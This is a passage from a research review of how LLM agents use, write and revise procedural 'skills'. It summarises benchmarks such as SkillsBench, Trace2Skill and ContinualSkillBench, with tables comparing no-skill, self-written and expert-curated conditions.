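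In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 84 tasks to compare agents that had no skills, agents that had skills curated by experts, and agents that wrote their own skills before starting.

### The SkillsBench experiment

The tasks resemble real professional work. In one, the agent compares a hedge fund's holdings in two quarterly filings. In another, it schedules a factory's machines around maintenance. The researchers chose the tasks from 322 submitted by 105 contributors. They estimate that about four-fifths of the ones they accepted would take a specialist at least an hour. The agent passes a task only if its output passes every automated test, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

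Each task comes with one or more curated skills. Each skill had to explain how to handle a class of tasks, and an automated audit checked for skills that gave away the answer, for instance by including expected values. The task instructions don't mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them and decide to use them.

To test self-written skills, Li and colleagues left the skills folder empty and added a prompt telling the model to work out what knowledge the task required, write one to five skill documents that would also be useful for similar tasks, and then solve the task with them. They intended this to isolate the effect of the model's "latent domain knowledge".

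They tested seven models, but Google's agent software didn't support self-written skills, which left five. The figures are the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6 | 32.0 | 44.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.7 |
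| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 | 25.0 | 44.7 |
| **Mean of these five** | **22.3** | **21.0** | **38.8** |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3 | – | 48.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6 | – | 41.2 |

Curated skills raised the pass rate by an average of 16.2 points across all seven models, while self-written skills lowered it by 1.3 points across the five that could use them. The paper's no-skills mean of 24.3% includes the two Gemini models, which are not in the self-written average of 21.0%, so comparing those two figures would overstate the loss as 3.3 points.

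Even the 1.3 points should probably be read as no change, because most of the scores have a margin of error of about three points either way. GPT-5.2's drop of 5.6 points is the only large one, and even there the margins of error overlap.

### Where the curated skills helped

The benefit of curated skills varied a great deal between fields. This table shows seven of the benchmark's 11 domains.

| Domain | Tasks | No skills | Curated skills | Gain |
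|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2 | 34.2% | 86.1% | +51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 3 | 1.0% | 42.9% | +41.9 |
| Natural science | 12 | 23.1% | 44.9% | +21.9 |
| Office work | 14 | 24.7% | 42.5% | +17.8 |
| Finance | 8 | 12.5% | 27.6% | +15.1 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 41.3% | 47.3% | +6.0 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 34.4% | 38.9% | +4.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where models have seen few relevant procedures in training. The low gain in software engineering fits this, since models train on enormous amounts of code. But the two largest gains come from five tasks in total, so the ranking could be quite different with other tasks.

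Individual cases suggest that curated skills do more than supply missing facts. No model completed the hedge fund task without a skill, because the agents couldn't find the right filings or misread them. With a skill that explained the regulator's database and the layout of the filings, 75% of attempts passed. On the factory task, agents without a skill ignored the maintenance periods and always failed. The pass rate rose to 68.6% with a skill that outlined how to set up the problem in OR-Tools, a widely used optimisation library. The models very likely knew of OR-Tools already, so this skill may have helped mainly by prompting them to use it.

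### Why didn't the self-written skills help?

Li and colleagues found two common failures in the trajectories. Sometimes the model recognised that it needed specialised knowledge but wrote something too vague to be useful, such as "use pandas for data processing", which names a Python library but not the functions to call. In fields such as manufacturing and finance, it often failed to recognise that the task required a special procedure and used general methods instead.

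The expense agent could fail in the same two ways. It might write "attach the correct supporting document" without specifying which one, or it might be unaware that the finance department has a rule about documents. Asking it to write down what it knows is unlikely to fix the second problem, because it doesn't know that anything is missing.

The paper concludes that effective skills need human expertise that models can't reliably produce. The failures above support this, but the average result is weaker evidence than it looks. The same model writes the skill and then uses it, so even a correct skill may add nothing. If the expense agent would have attached the itemised invoice anyway, writing "attach the itemised invoice" first won't improve its score. An unchanged pass rate could therefore mean that the skills were either wrong or correct but redundant.

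The result counts against the hope that models have a lot of relevant knowledge they would use if asked to write it out first. Tsui found something like this when the word "Wait" led models to correct errors they could already recognise, but asking models to write skills had no such effect on these tasks.

The experiment also doesn't test learning by reflection, because the models wrote their skills before attempting the task. An agent that derives skills from its own trajectories, as in Trace2Skill, has information these models lacked.

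Contributors to the benchmark also had to submit tasks that were much easier with skills, and reviewers ran agents with and without the skills to check that the skills made a difference. This favours tasks where the model lacks knowledge it needs and an expert has written that knowledge down. The 16.2-point gain is therefore not an estimate of what a typical skill adds to a typical task, and the benchmark is unusually hard for a model relying on its own knowledge.

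Curated skills also lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks. On one, about optimising a power grid, it fell by 14.3 points. Li and colleagues think such skills may conflict with what the model would otherwise do, or complicate a task it already handles well. So a drop in performance doesn't prove that a skill's content is false, whether a person or a model wrote it. The paper breaks down only the curated results by domain, so we can't tell whether self-written skills did better in software engineering than in manufacturing.

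### The revised benchmark and newer models

The revised version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 87 tasks in eight domains, with 18 combinations of model and agent software. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, almost the same gain as in the earlier version. They lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks, by at most 7.4 percentage points.

The new version also changed how models write their own skills. One session writes the skills but is told not to solve the task. It uses Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. A fresh session then attempts the task with only those skills.

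| Agent software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills now lowered scores by between 8.1 and 11.5 points. The procedure changed along with the models, so this doesn't show that stronger models write worse skills. The researchers also examined some of the most extreme cases and found several problems that had little to do with what the models knew.

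Ten of 12 Codex and Gemini trajectories showed no sign that the agent had read its skills. Unread skills would explain a lack of improvement, but not why those two agents lost more than 11 points. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes took effort away from the task. In one run, the model made a correct 3D file while preparing its skill, but the run ended before the solving session had produced anything.

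Some skills contained confident mistakes. In one task, the agent has to find the mass of a 3D-printed part. The model's skill included a critical warning that the scan was measured in millimetres, and the agent that followed it got the mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert had warned against this assumption in their own skill. However, the researchers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well, so the task may have been ambiguous.

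The clearest success was no better as evidence that a model can write procedures from what it already knows, because the information came from the environment rather than the model's weights. On a task about fixing a website's layout, the model inspected the site while writing its skill and listed the exact components to repair and the identifiers that the tests would check. The skill worked because it was close to an answer key for that one site. Li and colleagues accept that their result doesn't separate the quality of the skills from whether agents found them and how the two sessions interfered with each other.

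More recent models still benefit from curated skills. In Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a leaderboard updated on November 19, the ten models shown with and without skills gained between 17.6 and 25.4 points from them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the highest pass rate with skills, at 69.8%, while Claude Fable 5.1 reaches 61.6% and Claude Opus 5 reaches 60.4%. But Vals AI didn't test self-written skills, so these results can't show whether the newer models have become better at writing them.

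*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that its results aren't directly comparable with those of CoEvoSkills, a method that refines skills with the help of a verifier, because the benchmark's tasks have changed since CoEvoSkills was evaluated.

### Other tests of model-written skills

One objection to the original experiment is that extra text in the prompt might affect a model regardless of the text's content. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) controlled for this. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote one skill for each of four kinds of data work: cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports. The agent could research each subject first, so it wasn't limited to the knowledge in its weights. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks, answering each in a single response.

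They passed 68.3% of the tasks without a skill and 67.5% with one. When Huang replaced the skill with equally long instructions about office supplies, they passed 66.9%. These differences are too small to mean anything. Removing the examples or the reference notes from the skills didn't help either, which makes it less likely that a helpful part of each skill was cancelling out a harmful one.

Data cleaning and database queries are familiar work for a language model, so the skills seem to have been mostly redundant. But the study didn't compare them with expert-written skills, so it can't show whether any skill would have helped on these tasks.

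In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result. They collected 20 tasks, 17 adapted from SkillsBench, and made several versions of each. A model read a task's instructions and one example, then wrote its skills in a single pass with no feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted every version of the task with those skills.

Without skills, the model solved 10.2% of tasks. It solved 30.3% with skills written by one of six models, and 74.5% with skills written by humans. A judge model estimated that the self-generated skills covered 41% of the key points, compared with 93% for the human ones. The human score is high partly because the judge took some of its key points from the human skills. Even so, the comparison suggests that the model could write down a useful part of each procedure but not most of it.

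This conflicts with SkillsBench, and the reason isn't clear. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that their agent failed at least half the time without a skill, so scores had more room to rise than to fall. Different models often wrote and used the skills, which made the skills less likely to repeat what the model using them already knew. With only 20 tasks, large improvements on a few could produce the 20-point gain. A structured process didn't guarantee better skills, since an adapted version of Anthropic's skill-creator reached only 16.7% with the same writing model.

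*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model-written skills often beat handcrafted ones when a model answered each task in a single call. Weaker models benefited more consistently. On tasks for a generative AI specialist, skills added up to 14.2 points for the small model Gemma 4 E4B but 3.1 for GPT-5.4. Models can therefore write useful skills, but they have been much less reliable at writing skills that improve on what the same model would have done without them.

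### Do ready-made skills help outside the benchmark?

The gap between curated and self-written skills can also make human-written skills look better than they usually are. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) observes that nearly all the evidence for skills comes from experiments in which someone picked the right one for the task. Li and colleagues gave publicly available skills an average quality score of 6.2 out of 12, compared with 10.1 for those in their benchmark.

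Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public software engineering skills in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. Anyone can publish one, and models may have helped write some of them. For each skill, the researchers derived ten programming assignments from what the skill claimed to teach, then ran four combinations of model and agent software on them, with and without the skill. The average share of tests passed rose only from 76.6% without the skills to 76.9% with them.

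Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. With 98 skills and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results, so even these six may be due to chance. The best skill probably has a real effect, since it helped in all four combinations. It raised the share of tests passed from 59.6% to 77.3% by telling agents to use a particular configuration library, which agents never added in half of the runs without the skill. The most harmful skill, about running tasks concurrently, lowered the share by 17.0 points. Agents copied its templates even when these contradicted the assignment, for example by putting files in the wrong place.

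These results are consistent with SkillsBench, where skills produced a small gain in software engineering. A skill helped when it contained a specific requirement that the agent would otherwise have missed, and such requirements seem to be rare in a field that models know well.

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how much the benefit depends on having the right skill. They argue that the curated skills in SkillsBench nearly spell out the solutions. For instance, one task is to identify days of flooding at river monitoring stations. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the exact address of the flood thresholds and provide code for counting the days. The original audit was meant to stop skills from giving away answers, but a skill can pass such an audit and still supply most of the reasoning a task requires.

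Liu and colleagues therefore made the conditions gradually more realistic on 84 of the benchmark's tasks. At first they told the agent to load all the curated skills. Later the agent had to search a collection of about 34,000 public skills, and in the last condition they removed the curated skills from that collection.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
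| Curated, with instructions to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated, and the agent chooses which to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Only public skills that the agent finds itself | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

With only public skills, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 3 of its original 20 points of improvement, and the other two models did slightly worse than with no skills. Part of the loss came from having to search for and choose skills, since Claude's score had already fallen to 40.1% when the collection still included the curated ones. General skills also often lacked the precise information the task required.

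The researchers then had the agent explore the task and rewrite the skills it had found to fit what it learned. This recovered much of the lost performance when the original skills were reasonably relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line tasks with no curated skills, searching for skills and rewriting them raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. The model was again writing its own procedures, but here it could work from other people's skills and its own observations of the task.

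## Do skills drawn from an agent's own attempts help on new tasks?

Suppose the expense agent files fifty claims before it writes its skill. It can then draw on which claims the system accepted or rejected, as well as on its weights, so the skill could contain facts the model didn't know beforehand. The skill could also contain rules that fit only those fifty claims, so researchers test such skills on tasks the agent hasn't seen.

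### A test across five domains

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*. They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who studied self-correction in 2023. They used six models: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, and Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba.

Each model first attempted half of the tasks in a domain. An extractor, which could be the same model or another one, then wrote a skill from the record of those attempts, including whether each had succeeded. It read the trajectories one at a time and noted up to three patterns from each. It then merged the notes in groups of ten until one set remained, and turned that set into a skill of at most 3,000 characters. Finally, the first model attempted the other half of the tasks with the skill in its prompt.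 The gain is

Δ = score with the skill − score without a skill,

averaged over three runs. Five of the models served as extractors. Qwen3.5-9B did not, because it couldn't reliably follow the extraction procedure. With six models, five extractors and five domains, there were 150 pairings.

| Domain | Average gain, in points | Pairings that got worse | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
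| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | +0.5 | 14 of 30 | +7.5 | −3.5 |
| Spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) | +3.6 | 4 of 30 | +14.7 | −3.5 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | +2.1 | 4 of 30 | +4.7 | −1.6 |
| Web research (SEAL-0) | +2.3 | 10 of 30 | +10.7 | −5.7 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL-v4) | +2.9 | 5 of 30 | +8.1 | −4.3 |

Skills raised the score in 75% of the pairings and lowered it in 25%. If skills had no effect, about half of the pairings would get worse by chance, so this is good evidence that skills help on average, though only by about 2.3 points.

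On ALFWorld, the results differed by model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini gained with every extractor, while Flash-Lite and the two Qwen models lost in 12 of their 15 pairings. The overall figure hides this difference, because 47% of all pairings got worse, which on its own would suggest no effect. Luck may explain part of the difference, since each model's five gains are all measured against the same no-skill score. If that score was unusually high, all five gains would be too low.

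The pairings closest to a model teaching itself are the 25 in which the same model attempted the tasks, wrote the skill and used it. Scores rose in 19 of these and fell in five, with an average gain of 2.4 points. The average gain was about the same when a different model wrote the skill.

The benefit may be smaller with better agent software. When Huang and colleagues repeated part of the spreadsheet test with the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the average gain was only 0.4 points, and four of the 12 pairings got worse.

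### Why the best problem-solvers didn't write the best skills

In three of the five domains, the extractor that was best at the tasks wrote the least helpful skills, although in tool calling the difference was negligible. On spreadsheets, for example, GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks by itself, but its skills added only 1.7 points on average, while Flash-Lite's added 5.9. Across all five domains, skills written by the two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Flash-Lite, added about 3.1 points each. Skills written by the larger models from the same families, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, added 2.1 and 1.8. *WikiSkill* (2026) also reports that stronger models don't necessarily write better skills.

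One reason may be that specific warnings help more than general advice, judging by two skills written from GPT-5.4's spreadsheet attempts. The skill Flash-Lite wrote added 14.7 points. It warned that a formula isn't calculated when a program writes it into a file, so the agent should work out the value and write that instead. It also said to delete rows from the bottom up, because deleting a row changes the numbers of those below it. The skill GPT-5.4 wrote added 4.3 points and contained more general advice, such as "Resolve the contract before coding".

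GPT-5.4 probably knew both facts already. After reading its trajectories, Huang and colleagues concluded that skills gave it no new ability but led it to choose the more reliable method more often. This fits the strong form of the prior-knowledge assumption, in which experience reminds the model of something it knows. The attempts still mattered because they showed which of the many things it knew were relevant to these tasks.

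A sound procedure can also be too difficult for the model that receives it. When given a skill, Qwen3.5-9B replaced its simple way of rewriting spreadsheets with one that preserved their structure better, but made more mistakes carrying it out. To address this, *Skill Transfer* (2026) compares a strong and a weak agent's attempts at the same tasks, finds where the weak agent goes wrong, and edits the skill at those points.

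### What a skill can learn from failures

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini write skills from five sets of attempts, ranging from all successes to all failures. The skills written only from failures were consistently the worst. The best mix was mostly successes for spreadsheets and software, but mostly failures for ALFWorld, where a failed attempt often reveals an invalid action or a dead end.

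Without any successes, an expense agent could list many things to avoid after fifty rejections and still not know what to attach.

Which model made the attempts also matters. In another spreadsheet test, GPT-5.4 mini wrote one skill from GPT-5.4's attempts and another from Qwen3.5-9B's. The skill from GPT-5.4's attempts helped all six models, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The one from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts helped some models slightly but lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points.

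*Learning by Doing* (2026) offers related evidence about skills drawn from a teacher agent's successful attempts. The skills raised the success rate by 5.0 points on 27 tasks that the teacher had passed one to three times, and by 0.6 points on 30 tasks that it had never passed. Either gain could be due to chance, given the wide margins of error. The pattern is plausible, though, because an agent that knows little about a domain rarely succeeds in it and so has the fewest useful examples where it most needs them.

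### Can a model recognise a good skill by reading it?

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model could choose the better of two skills. They gave GPT-5.4 pairs of skills that different extractors had written for the same model and domain. It was right 46.4% of the time on 151 pairs whose gains differed by more than half a point, which is no better than chance. When the gains differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. That figure may come from very few pairs, since three right answers out of 19 would produce it.

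Rewriting a skill as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist or ordinary paragraphs had no detectable effect on how useful it was to any of the models tested.

To find out what did matter, the researchers had GPT-5.4 analyse 17 pairs with large differences in gain and describe how the more useful skill differed. This produced seven candidate criteria. They kept three that agreed well with the measured gains:

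- The skill explains why agents fail.
- It gives specific steps that refer to the tools and objects in the task.
- It lists harmful actions to avoid.

When GPT-5.4 judged the 151 pairs again using this rubric, its accuracy rose to 73.8%.

That figure probably overstates how well the rubric works. The 17 pairs came from the same set of results as the 151, and the criteria were tested on pairs they had helped to explain. Even if all 17 were among the 151 and GPT-5.4 judged every one correctly, its accuracy on the rest would still be about 70%, so those pairs alone can't account for the improvement. But the same skill appears in several pairs, so the remaining pairs aren't really new. The 17 could also make up much of the group with the largest gaps, so the improvement there is harder to trust. A fairer test would use models and domains that weren't used to develop the rubric.

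Huang and colleagues also added the rubric to the instructions for writing skills. Across three models and three domains, the new skills beat the originals in all nine combinations, by 1.55 points on average. A rubric that GPT-5.4 wrote without seeing any results, with criteria such as clarity and tone, lowered scores by 0.59 points on average.

This is better evidence because the skills were new, although the models and domains were not. The gain of 1.55 points is modest, and smaller than the difference between the paper's two no-skill scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro on spreadsheets, 35.8% and 37.5%. Still, nine improvements out of nine are unlikely to be luck. The rubric didn't eliminate negative transfer. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-35B solved 57.2% of the tasks with no skill, 53.7% with the original skill and 54.1% with the one written under the rubric.

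### Starting from an expert's skill or from the model's own

In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much experience adds when the agent already has a skill. They started once from Anthropic's published spreadsheet skill and once from a draft that a Qwen model wrote from its own knowledge.

An agent attempts 200 practice tasks with the starting skill. The same model then studies each attempt separately and suggests changes to the skill. For a failed attempt, it can open the files, compare the result with the correct answer and check that a fix works. It discards failures that it can't explain. The model then merges all the suggestions into one revised skill, giving priority to those that recur across attempts.

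The table shows the percentage of 200 new spreadsheet tasks that each model solved. In the rows with practice, the model learned from its own successes and failures.

| Skill | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 19.0 |
| Model's draft | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Model's draft, revised after practice | 40.2 | 24.5 |
| Expert's skill | 48.3 | 9.7 |
| Expert's skill, revised after practice | 69.8 | 29.7 |

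The draft was about as useful as having no skill, which agrees with SkillsBench. Practice made it much better for the larger model, and it did better still, at 49.0%, when that model learned only from its failures. These failures came with correct answers, unlike the all-failure sets in the previous study. After practice on 200 tasks, the larger model's draft was about as useful as the expert's original skill. But practice also improved the expert's skill, and the revised version was still about 21 points ahead.

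The expert's skill roughly halved the smaller model's score, but revising the skill after practice made it the best one that model had. Experience can therefore help adapt a good procedure to a model that couldn't use it as written.

Ni and colleagues also tested a simpler analysis, in which the model read the log of a failed attempt but couldn't open the files, see the correct answer or test a fix. When the larger model started from its own draft and learned from failures, it scored 49.0% with the full analysis but 27.2% with the simpler one, which removed nearly all the benefit of practice. When it started from the expert's skill, it scored 65.8% with the full analysis and 67.0% with the simpler one.

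One explanation is that the expert's skill gave the model enough background to make sense of the log. However, when the smaller model revised the expert's skill for the larger one, the result was 37.8% with the simpler analysis, compared with 65.0% with the full analysis. Background knowledge may therefore reduce the need for good feedback only when the model analysing the attempts is strong enough.

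The two kinds of analysis clearly differed on the cause or the remedy in 18 of the 33 failures compared. When the log contained a parsing error, 57% of the simpler analyses and 14% of the full analyses gave it as the cause of the failure. In one case, the simpler analysis listed three nonexistent causes for a failure although the output was already correct. The model had the same difficulty with credit assignment as a Reflexion agent, and access to the files and answers helped it avoid plausible but false explanations.

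### Do lessons from practice carry over?

A skill can improve an agent's performance on practice tasks without helping much on new ones. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured this in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* Using one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, they ran six methods of making skills, including Trace2Skill, on each of six benchmarks, which produced 36 finished skills.

Of the 36 skills, 21 raised the agent's score on the practice tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, five of those 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 skills left the agent below its no-skill score on the new tasks.

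The skills that carried over badly often turned a detail of one practice task into a general rule. One instruction was to create a summary file when the task required one, and a later revision changed it to always create one. The score rose by five points on the practice tasks and fell by five on the new ones. The expense agent would make the same mistake if it attached a hotel invoice to every claim because that had worked for hotel claims.

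Piao and colleagues found that a model given a rubric judged skills much better than GPT-5.4 did without one. It agreed with the test results on which of two finished skills was better in 86% of pairs. The rubric gave the most weight to whether a skill described a reusable procedure. Its criteria match the faults the researchers had noticed in the same set of skills, so the result needs confirming on other skills. The model was poor at predicting whether a single revision would help, and it judged both a helpful revision and a harmful one to be harmful.

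In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit on long tasks such as repairing a computer system or running a business workflow. They started with a short, general skill, written by a person, that tells the agent to check its work fully before claiming to have finished. Three automatic methods then revised the skill using the agent's own attempts. With the 16 resulting skills, agents scored on average only 0.1 points higher than with the original and read about 16% more text.

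The gains reported during the methods' development were larger. Each method tried several revisions on at most 30 tasks and kept the one that scored highest, so scores could rise by chance even if no revision helped. Zhou and colleagues calculated the gain that would come from picking the top scorer among identical skills and found that it could account for the reported gains.

A useful skill may apply to only one kind of work. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* reports that revising a PDF-handling skill improved results by 11.7 and 6.2 points in two professional roles. Results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points when agents used a skill revised for a different role.

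### Keeping skills up to date

An agent in real use would keep revising its skills as new tasks arrived. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sequences of 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and maths. The tasks get harder, and later ones often require abilities the agent practised on earlier ones. After each task, the agent sees its score and the evaluator's feedback, and can add or revise skills.

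Working through the tasks in sequence gave a higher average score than starting each task afresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks where both versions produced a valid answer. But the agents working in sequence also kept their earlier context and feedback, so Guan and colleagues ran another version in which the agents kept these but wrote no skills, using GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 on law, finance and healthcare.

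| What the agent kept between tasks | Average score, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Earlier context and feedback | 0.585 |
| Earlier context, feedback and its own skills | 0.582 |

Having the agent write skills added nothing, on average, to what it gained from the earlier tasks and feedback. Skills tended to help when answers had to match exactly, but agents without them usually did better on open-ended questions.

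Giving an agent the raw record of an earlier attempt can also hurt its performance. In *EconSkills* (2026), web agents completed 41.0% of new tasks with no help, 49.3% with a skill that the researchers had matched to the task, and only 7.0% with the full record of a successful attempt at a similar task. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) notes that such records often include long explorations and failed branches, which a skill can leave out.

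Guan and colleagues found that the weaker GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accumulated 384 skills across the five fields, while the newer, stronger GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often. Another model also rated GPT-5.3-Codex's skills higher, but it based its ratings on reading the text, which is a poor guide to usefulness. The reuse figures are more informative and suggest that GPT-4o had trouble combining related lessons into one procedure.

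Even so, GPT-4o gained more from working through the sequence than Claude Opus 4.7 did, so the benefit didn't simply increase with model strength. But a model may need a minimum level of competence to benefit. The researchers stopped a trial with Qwen3-32B after 32 finance tasks because 118 of its 208 shell commands had failed. On one task, the model kept submitting slightly altered versions of the same broken code, and 57 of its 58 tool calls failed.

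*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written before and after an attempt, using 100 tasks that each contain several similar problems. After the first attempt, the agent writes a skill and does the same task again in a fresh workspace. This tests whether a lesson helps with a repeated task, which should be easier than helping with a new one. These are the average scores, in percent, with an agent program called nanobot.

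| Model | No skill | Skill written before an attempt | Skill written after an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5 | 59.9 | 54.3 |

DeepSeek created no skills after its first attempts, so its collapse to 1.0% can't be negative transfer from a bad skill. A failure somewhere in the procedure seems more likely. The other changes are small, and each comes from a single run. With another agent program, OpenClaw, no model scored above 20% even without skills, and the two models whose scores collapsed after an attempt had also created no skills.

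A further check on four tasks shows that such small tests can be misleading. Skills written beforehand raised the average score by 4.1 points, but an empty skill raised it by 19.8. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to random variation and partly to the instructions that accompany a skill. On another 12 tasks, writing and using skills cost about three times as much as working without them and slightly lowered the score.

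Revision can do more harm when the agent has no feedback. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports that models made expert-written skills worse with each round of rewriting. To estimate what a model already knew, the researchers had it write skills given only the topic. The rewritten skills became more like these, losing first what the model had not known. The researchers then tested restoring lost items and concluded that their removal had caused the decline. A skill for filing expenses would therefore be more likely to lose the Leeds office's cost-centre code, which the model can't replace, than the advice to keep receipts.

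### Where experience makes up for missing knowledge

Experience seems to help most when an agent already succeeds some of the time and needs to learn how its tools behave or what form an answer should take. Spreadsheets are one example because a single wrong assumption about formulas can spoil many tasks. Trace2Skill also worked well on questions about scanned documents, where Qwen3.5-122B practised on 50 examples and raised its accuracy on the remaining questions from 70.3% to 92.5%. On maths problems, where the model already scored 91%, skills drawn from its own attempts added only two to four points.

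An agent can improve its scores in a professional field without learning the subject. ContinualSkillBench's largest average gain was in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions with one exact answer rose from 32% to 86%, with or without skills. The model may have learned more about which form of answer the evaluator accepted than about medicine. A skill that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in the same field contains vaccination schedules, which the model could have recalled from its weights. It also contains a warning to write the output file first because some turns get cut off, which the model could only have learned from the environment.

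Results on more specialised work are less encouraging. None of the six methods Piao and colleagues tested beat the no-skill agent on a set of tasks using programs for analysing biological data, though all six beat it on a set of health questions. One of the six had the model write a skill once and never revise it, so at least some of the benefit on the health questions didn't depend on repeated practice.

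Practice can sometimes replace general advice. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna started one set of business workflows with a three-word skill. Two of the automatic methods then raised its score by 18 and 19 points, to about the level it reached when those methods started from the human-written skill. On customer-service tasks, the same methods didn't raise its score. The human-written skill contained no specialist knowledge of either field, so these results don't show that practice can replace an expert.

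These results mostly support the weak form of the prior-knowledge assumption. To learn something new from practice, an agent needs enough knowledge to succeed occasionally and enough feedback to work out why it succeeded. Fifty claims with visible outcomes might well teach the expense agent which document a hotel claim needs. They wouldn't teach it the company's rule for relocation costs if none of them involved a relocation, though someone in finance could write that rule in a single line.

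## What happens when stored lessons are ignored or wrong?

The expense agent has to find the rule about relocation costs when a relocation claim comes in, and then follow it, no matter who wrote the rule. If the rule is wrong, following it does more harm than overlooking it, so making an agent rely more on its memory helps only if the memory is correct.

### Do agents use the lessons they store?

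The first obstacle is retrieving the right lesson. In the Continual-ARC experiments, the agent retrieved the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available (26%), so the rule's quality made no difference on the other 114.

Even a lesson that reaches the prompt may have little effect. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built ExpeL, tested this by tampering with agents' memories. They call an agent faithful to its experience if its behaviour depends on the contents of that experience, so corrupting the contents should change what a faithful agent does.

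The study covered nine sets of tasks and 13 models, from a very small Qwen model to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used four memory systems: ExpeL, ReasoningBank, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory, which is for teams of agents. ReasoningBank gives the agent only general lessons. The other three also give it records of past attempts.

The researchers spoiled these records by emptying them, shuffling their steps, or swapping in records of unrelated tasks. They spoiled the lessons by emptying them, corrupting some of the words, or replacing them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols. In one example, the agent had to find out why a Russian grand duke's wife died. One of its lessons was to look up the exact name when search results conflict. The irrelevant statements used as replacements included "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

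Corrupting the stored records usually lowered performance. With Qwen3-235B, G-Memory's success rate on the ALFWorld household tasks fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when records of unrelated tasks replaced the curated examples. With GPT-5.2, it fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the steps in the agents' own past attempts were in the wrong order.

Corrupting the lessons usually made little difference. Qwen3-235B still scored 77.6% on ALFWorld when its lessons were replaced with symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ExpeL on HotPotQA, scored 53% with its real lessons and 47% to 56% with corrupted ones. Larger models scored higher overall but were no more sensitive to the content of their lessons.

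Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered the success rate on all four kinds of web task, but replacing them with irrelevant sentences or symbols did little harm and sometimes helped slightly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent benefits from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. ReasoningBank also makes the agent consider at each step whether to use its memory, which might encourage it to work more carefully even when the memory is useless. In EvoClawBench's small check, an empty skill also raised the average score, and by more than the real skills did.

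### Overlooked, empty or already known?

One possible explanation is that models overlook the lessons. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of several Qwen3 models. The lessons had little influence and past attempts had a moderate amount, while the record of the current attempt dominated in the later stages of processing. These estimates are approximate and don't show whether a model missed useful lessons or rightly ignored useless ones.

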